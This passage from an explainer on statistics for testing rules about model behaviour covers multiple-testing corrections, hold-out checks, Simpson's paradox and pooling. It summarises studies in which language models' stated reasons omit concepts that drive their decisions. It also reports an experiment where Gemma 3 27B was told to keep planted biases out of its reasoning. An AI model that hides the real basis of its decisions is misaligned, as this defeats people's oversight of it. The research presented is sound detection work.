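| I was a bit … with this game's performance. | disappointed | 32% | unsatisfied | 2% |
| It is just a … item. | small | 60% | usual | 8% |
| People should … others more. | support | 62% | back | 1% |
| People shouldn't fret over this … | crisis | 62% | situation | 2% |

Without the control words, the falls could have come from adding any sentence. But the researchers wrote only eight sentences and chose the words by hand, so the table shows that some of the listed words have large effects, not how many do.

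Condition rules need a different baseline, which is how common the answer is overall. In Hämäläinen and Webb's database, 70% of patients don't have heart disease. The rule "if someone drinks coffee, they don't have heart disease" also has a precision of 70%, so coffee makes no difference. Dividing a rule's precision by the overall rate gives its lift, which is 1 for coffee and 1.14 for sport. A rule can have high precision even when its if-part makes its then-part less likely. On one standard dataset, a search for frequent rules with high precision returned more than 197 million rules before it returned one whose if-part made its then-part more likely.

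### Fifty chances to find something

Suppose every colour had the same true flip rate of 35%. The chance of 13 or more flips in 20 edits would be about 0.006 for any one colour. The investigator picked green out of 50 colours because its result was striking, and a result this extreme is much less surprising when any of the 50 could have produced it. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the probability by the number of tests, which gives 0.30, far above the usual limit of 0.05. Equivalently, it lowers the limit for each colour to 0.05/50, or 0.001.

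The 35% average includes the green edits. Fisher's exact test, which Hämäläinen and Webb call a safe choice, avoids this by taking the 140 flips as given and calculating the probability that 13 or more would fall on the 20 green questions at random. That probability is 0.005, or 0.25 after correction, so the conclusion is the same.

The more rules a program tests, the more false ones will tend to pass by chance. Someone who tests 100,000 false rules at the 0.05 level should expect about 5,000 to pass. The correction for multiple testing has to count every rule the program could have reported, including those that nobody wrote down because they looked uninteresting.

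Bonferroni limits the chance of accepting even one false rule, so it rejects many true ones. Hämäläinen and Webb describe several ways to lose fewer:

- **Holm's method** compares the smallest probability with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on until one fails. It accepts every rule that Bonferroni would, and sometimes more.
- **The Benjamini–Hochberg method** limits the expected share of false rules among those accepted. It sorts the probabilities, finds the last one that is no larger than its position × 0.05/50, and accepts everything up to there. Green would pass if six other colours had smaller probabilities, because the limit for seventh place is 0.007. This suits an investigator who is drawing up a list for further study and can tolerate a few mistakes.
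- **Removing tests that can't succeed** reduces the number to correct for. A colour with five edits has a probability of 0.35⁵, or 0.005, even if every answer flips. If 30 of the 50 colours have five edits or fewer, none of them could pass, so the investigator can correct for 20 tests. That brings green to 0.12, which is still too high.
- **Layered limits** give simple rules a better chance. With 50 rules about a colour and 500 about a colour in one type of question, each group could get half of the 0.05. A simple rule would then need a probability below 0.0005 and a more specific one below 0.00005.

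More specific rules also need a test of whether the extra condition adds anything. In the patient database, 80% of people who play sport don't have heart disease, compared with 80.8% of women who play sport. The longer rule has higher precision, but the difference could easily be chance. Similarly, if 20 questions are about green, and 6 of the 8 counting questions flip along with 7 of the other 12, limiting the rule to counting questions raises its flip rate from 65% to 75%. By Fisher's test, a gap at least this large in favour of counting questions would arise by chance 39% of the time. Methods that merge local rules can generate thousands of such variants, each of which appears to succeed only because a simpler rule does.

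### Testing a rule on new questions

An investigator who notices green because of its 13 flips can't confirm the rule on the same 20 questions, because they would count the same 13 flips again. Hold-out evaluation avoids this in three steps:

1. Split the data into an exploratory part and a test part.
2. Search the exploratory part in any way at all, and choose a few rules.
3. Test only those rules on the other part, correcting for the number chosen.

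If the investigator chooses five rules, the limit for each becomes 0.01 instead of 0.001, but each part of the data has fewer cases. Suppose half of the green questions go into the test part and 7 of those 10 flip. The chance of at least 7 flips at a true rate of 35% is 0.026, so the green rule fails even though its flip rate has gone up. Hämäläinen and Webb also warn that the result may depend on how the data happen to be split.

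Someone who can query the model can do better by making new edits. With one rule chosen in advance and 40 new questions about green, 20 flips would be enough to show a rate above 35%. If the true rate is 65%, the test has about a 98% chance of success. But the true rate is probably lower, because the investigator picked green for its unusually high count, and luck tends to contribute to such counts. At a true rate of 50%, the chance of success falls to 56%, so a cautious investigator would plan for more than 40 questions.

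### When an average hides opposite behaviour

A large sample doesn't help if it mixes cases that behave differently. Suppose half of the 400 edits use a near colour and half a distant one:

| Question type | Near colour | Distant colour |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Other | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All | 70 of 200 (35%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

The distance between the colours raises the flip rate by 30 points in counting questions and lowers it by 30 points in the others. These effects cancel out in the average in the bottom row, so a global rule based on that average would be wrong for both groups of questions.

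An average can also point the wrong way when both groups agree. Suppose the near colours had gone mostly into counting questions:

| Question type | Near colour | Distant colour |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 75 of 150 (50%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Other | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| All | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

Distant colours now flip a larger share of answers in both types of question, yet near colours flip a larger share overall. This is the Yule–Simpson paradox, and it arises because answers to counting questions flip more often whatever the colour, and most of the near colours are in counting questions.

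An investigator who edits inputs can try a near and a distant colour in every question, which someone who only observes data can't do. Both columns then contain the same questions, which removes the second problem. The first problem remains, so the investigator still has to look at subgroups, and each one adds to the number of tests.

### Pooling evidence across questions

Judging every colour separately wastes information, because results for the other colours help show what is plausible for green. A compromise called partial pooling moves each estimate towards the average, and moves it furthest where there is least evidence. A simple version adds 20 imaginary edits to each colour, 7 of them flips to match the average rate. Green becomes 20 of 40, or 50%. Blue, with 120 real edits, only moves from 25% to 26%, while mauve falls from 100% to 38%. A full hierarchical model also estimates from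 the data how strongly to pool.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used a hierarchical model to estimate which concepts influence language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, and compared those concepts with the reasons the models gave. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Its explanations never cited gender, but it picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it picked the candidate who was now the woman 70% of the time.

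They measure a concept's effect by how far an edit shifts the whole distribution of answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ *P*′(*y*) log(*P*′(*y*)/*P*(*y*))

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of trials in which the model gives answer *y* before the edit, and *P*′(*y*) is the share afterwards. The first candidate's share rose from 26% to 70%, so the effect is 0.70 log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42 with natural logarithms. The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it can't be negative. Random variation between trials therefore tends to push it above zero, so a small positive value is not evidence of an effect.

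The main experiments used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 about medical cases. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, put each concept into a category such as "identity" or "behaviour", and wrote versions with that concept removed or, for the bias questions, changed. Each tested model answered every version 50 times. The statistical model assumed that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size across the dataset, but allowed the direction of those effects to differ between questions.

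That freedom matters because effects go in both directions. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale, one of them asks for help with the measurements, and the model has to say who is incompetent. Both GPT models chose the man asking for help more often when he was rich, against the usual stereotype, while other questions showed effects that matched stereotypes. Averaging the directions would have cancelled out some of these effects.

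Pooling effect sizes can also distort them. If one concept in a category matters far more than the rest, pooling will lower its estimated effect towards theirs and raise theirs. Matton and colleagues add that the method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

Thirty questions also left a lot of uncertainty. The researchers scored how well each model's explanations matched the real effects, with 1 for a perfect correlation. On the bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 (90% interval 0.42–1.00), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 (0.28–0.91) and GPT-4o 0.56 (0.24–0.86). These intervals overlap so much that other questions could easily change the ranking. For the bake-sale question alone, GPT-4o scored −0.34, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.28, so even the sign was uncertain.

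### A search with the safeguards built in

Arcuschin and colleagues combined several of these remedies in their search for influences that language models don't mention. They had seven models make yes-or-no decisions about 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

For each task, a language model read only 30 applications and proposed concepts that might affect the decision. It wasn't shown the tested models' answers, so it couldn't base a concept on accidental patterns in them. However, this search can miss influences as unexpected as the left-lane bias that GIFT found.

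The researchers then had a language model write two versions of each application, one with more of the concept and one with less. They used McNemar's test to compare the number of applicants accepted only in the first version with the number accepted only in the second, and applied a Bonferroni correction for all the concepts tested.

Comparing the number of flips in each direction solves much of the baseline problem, because random flips should go each way equally often. In the religion result for Claude Sonnet 4, the reported effect of 3.7 points and its *p*-value together imply that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions (14%) flipped, roughly 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 against. Most of these flips cancelled out, so the net effect was much smaller than the flip rate.

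As with CaCE, opposite effects on different applicants can still cancel out. The researchers used one job description, for software engineering. They found a preference for women, but acknowledge that it might differ for nurses or chief executives.

Testing every concept on every application would be expensive, so they started with 200 and doubled the number at each stage. Checking results repeatedly gives chance several opportunities to produce a false alarm. They therefore set a much stricter limit at early stages:

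α*ₛ* = 2(1 − Φ(*z*/√*t*))

Here *t* is the share of the data used so far, Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability, and *z* is the value that gives the intended limit when *t* = 1. With the limit of 0.001 from the colour example, stopping after 100 of 400 edits would require a probability below about 5 in 100 billion, and stopping after 200 would require one below about 3 in a million, so only very strong effects end the search early. The researchers also dropped concepts that had less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, the two rules saved about a third of the queries.

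Most of the effects were small. In hiring, they ranged from about 3 to 5 percentage points. Across the tasks, every significant gender effect favoured women and every significant effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. These results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be, because all the edits came from the same method, which could have repeated the same off-target change. A quality check had already removed 42% of the proposed concepts because their edits changed other things too.

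An effect that only just passes a strict test was probably helped by chance, so its reported size is more likely to be too high than too low. The researchers describe the effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict tests discard borderline cases, but this only makes the list of effects too short. Only 67% of the reported effects had a 95% interval that excluded zero, which is odd because they had all passed a stricter test. The intervals may not account for the pairing.

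Two other checks are more reassuring. The researchers repeated the loan search on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds. They found a gender effect in all five runs and an effect of English proficiency in four, and no two runs gave opposite results. They also planted biases in Gemma 3 27B and told the model to keep half of them out of its reasoning. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identified the direction of each correctly, and correctly set aside all 40 that the model stated openly.

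### Breaking a rule's conditions

Condition rules often come from unedited data, so an investigator may want to check whether a rule's conditions affect the model's output. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, describes a test that it credits to *PyExplainer*, a paper by Pornprasit, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues on explaining predictions about which code changes will introduce bugs. The investigator takes inputs that a rule covers, edits them so that they no longer meet its conditions, and counts how many answers change. Also measuring the average change in the model's probability can reveal an effect too small to change the answer.

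Take the rule "if an applicant is 25 or under, has no job and asks for more than 5,000, the model denies the loan". An investigator could break one condition at a time for 100 applicants it covers, with invented results like these:

| Edit | Loans approved |
|---|---|
| Raise the age to 30 | 3 |
| Give the applicant a job | 58 |
| Lower the request to 5,000 | 41 |
| Change the telephone number | 3 |

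Changing the telephone number provides the baseline. Raising the age has no more effect than that, so age may be in the rule only because most of the unemployed applicants were young. Breaking all three conditions at once would have flipped many answers without showing that age had so little effect. Breaking only one condition can also mislead if two conditions can substitute for each other, so breaking pairs is worth trying when single edits have no effect.

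The test checks whether a rule's conditions are necessary, but a condition rule is true as long as they are sufficient. In Amgoud and Cooper's outing model, the rule "if it is freezing and the friend likes reading, the answer is cinema" has no exceptions. It would still fail this test for weather, because changing the weather to mild still gives "cinema". To test whether the conditions are sufficient, an investigator has to keep them fixed and vary everything else, as Anchors does.

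### Several rules for the same flips

Even a rule that passes every statistical test may be wrong, because other rules can make the same predictions. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, ran into this problem when building ArticulateRules, a set of tasks in which a language model sorts strings of five words according to a simple rule. A model whose answers perfectly fit the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" might be using "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'". "Zyrpluk" is a made-up word, so the two rules agree on every ordinary input, and testing more ordinary inputs wouldn't show which one the model uses.

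Suppose a model answers "true" for "lizard lamp river stone blue" and "false" when "shoe" replaces "lizard". At least five rules fit this flip, but they predict different answers to further edits:

| Edited input | Contains "lizard" | Contains "lizard" or "zyrpluk" | Starts with "lizard" | Contains "lizard" in any capitals | Names a reptile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp lizard river stone blue | True | True | False | True | True |
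| LIZARD lamp river stone blue | False | False | False | True | True |
| gecko lamp river stone blue | False | False | False | False | True |
| zyrpluk lamp river stone blue | False | True | False | False | False |

The four edits give each rule a different pattern of answers. Sherburn and colleagues used 15 kinds of edit, including misspelling a word, moving it, translating it and putting a space inside it. No finite set of edits can exclude every rival rule, because another made-up word could always replace "zyrpluk". The researchers therefore aimed for at least 90% accuracy on kinds of edit the model hadn't been trained on, and otherwise assumed that the simpler rule was more likely.

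Testing the model on a kind of edit it had not been trained on proved demanding. The researchers trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, until it followed ten of the rules perfectly on ordinary inputs. They then trained it on all but one kind of edit and tested it on the one left out. It scored above 90% on all ten rules when the left-out edit inserted misleading instructions, on six when it inserted spaces, and on only three when it added text formatting. An investigator who had tested only the misleading instructions would have been much too confident about the rules.

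The flips for green have rival explanations too. The model may depend on that colour in particular. It may respond to any colour in a counting question, if most of the questions about green involve counting. Or it may react to rare replacement words, if green was often replaced with one. Three sets of edits would separate these:

| New edit | If green matters | If counting questions are the cause | If rare words are the cause |
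|---|---|---|---|
| Green → red in "what" questions | Many flips | Few flips | Few flips |
| Blue → red in counting questions | Few flips | Many flips | Few flips |
| Blue → darkturquoise in "what" questions | Few flips | Few flips | Many flips |

If "many" means about 65% and "few" means about 12%, then 20 edits of each kind would usually be enough to tell them apart. Another 400 edits like the original ones might not be enough, because they would mix the same three causes together.
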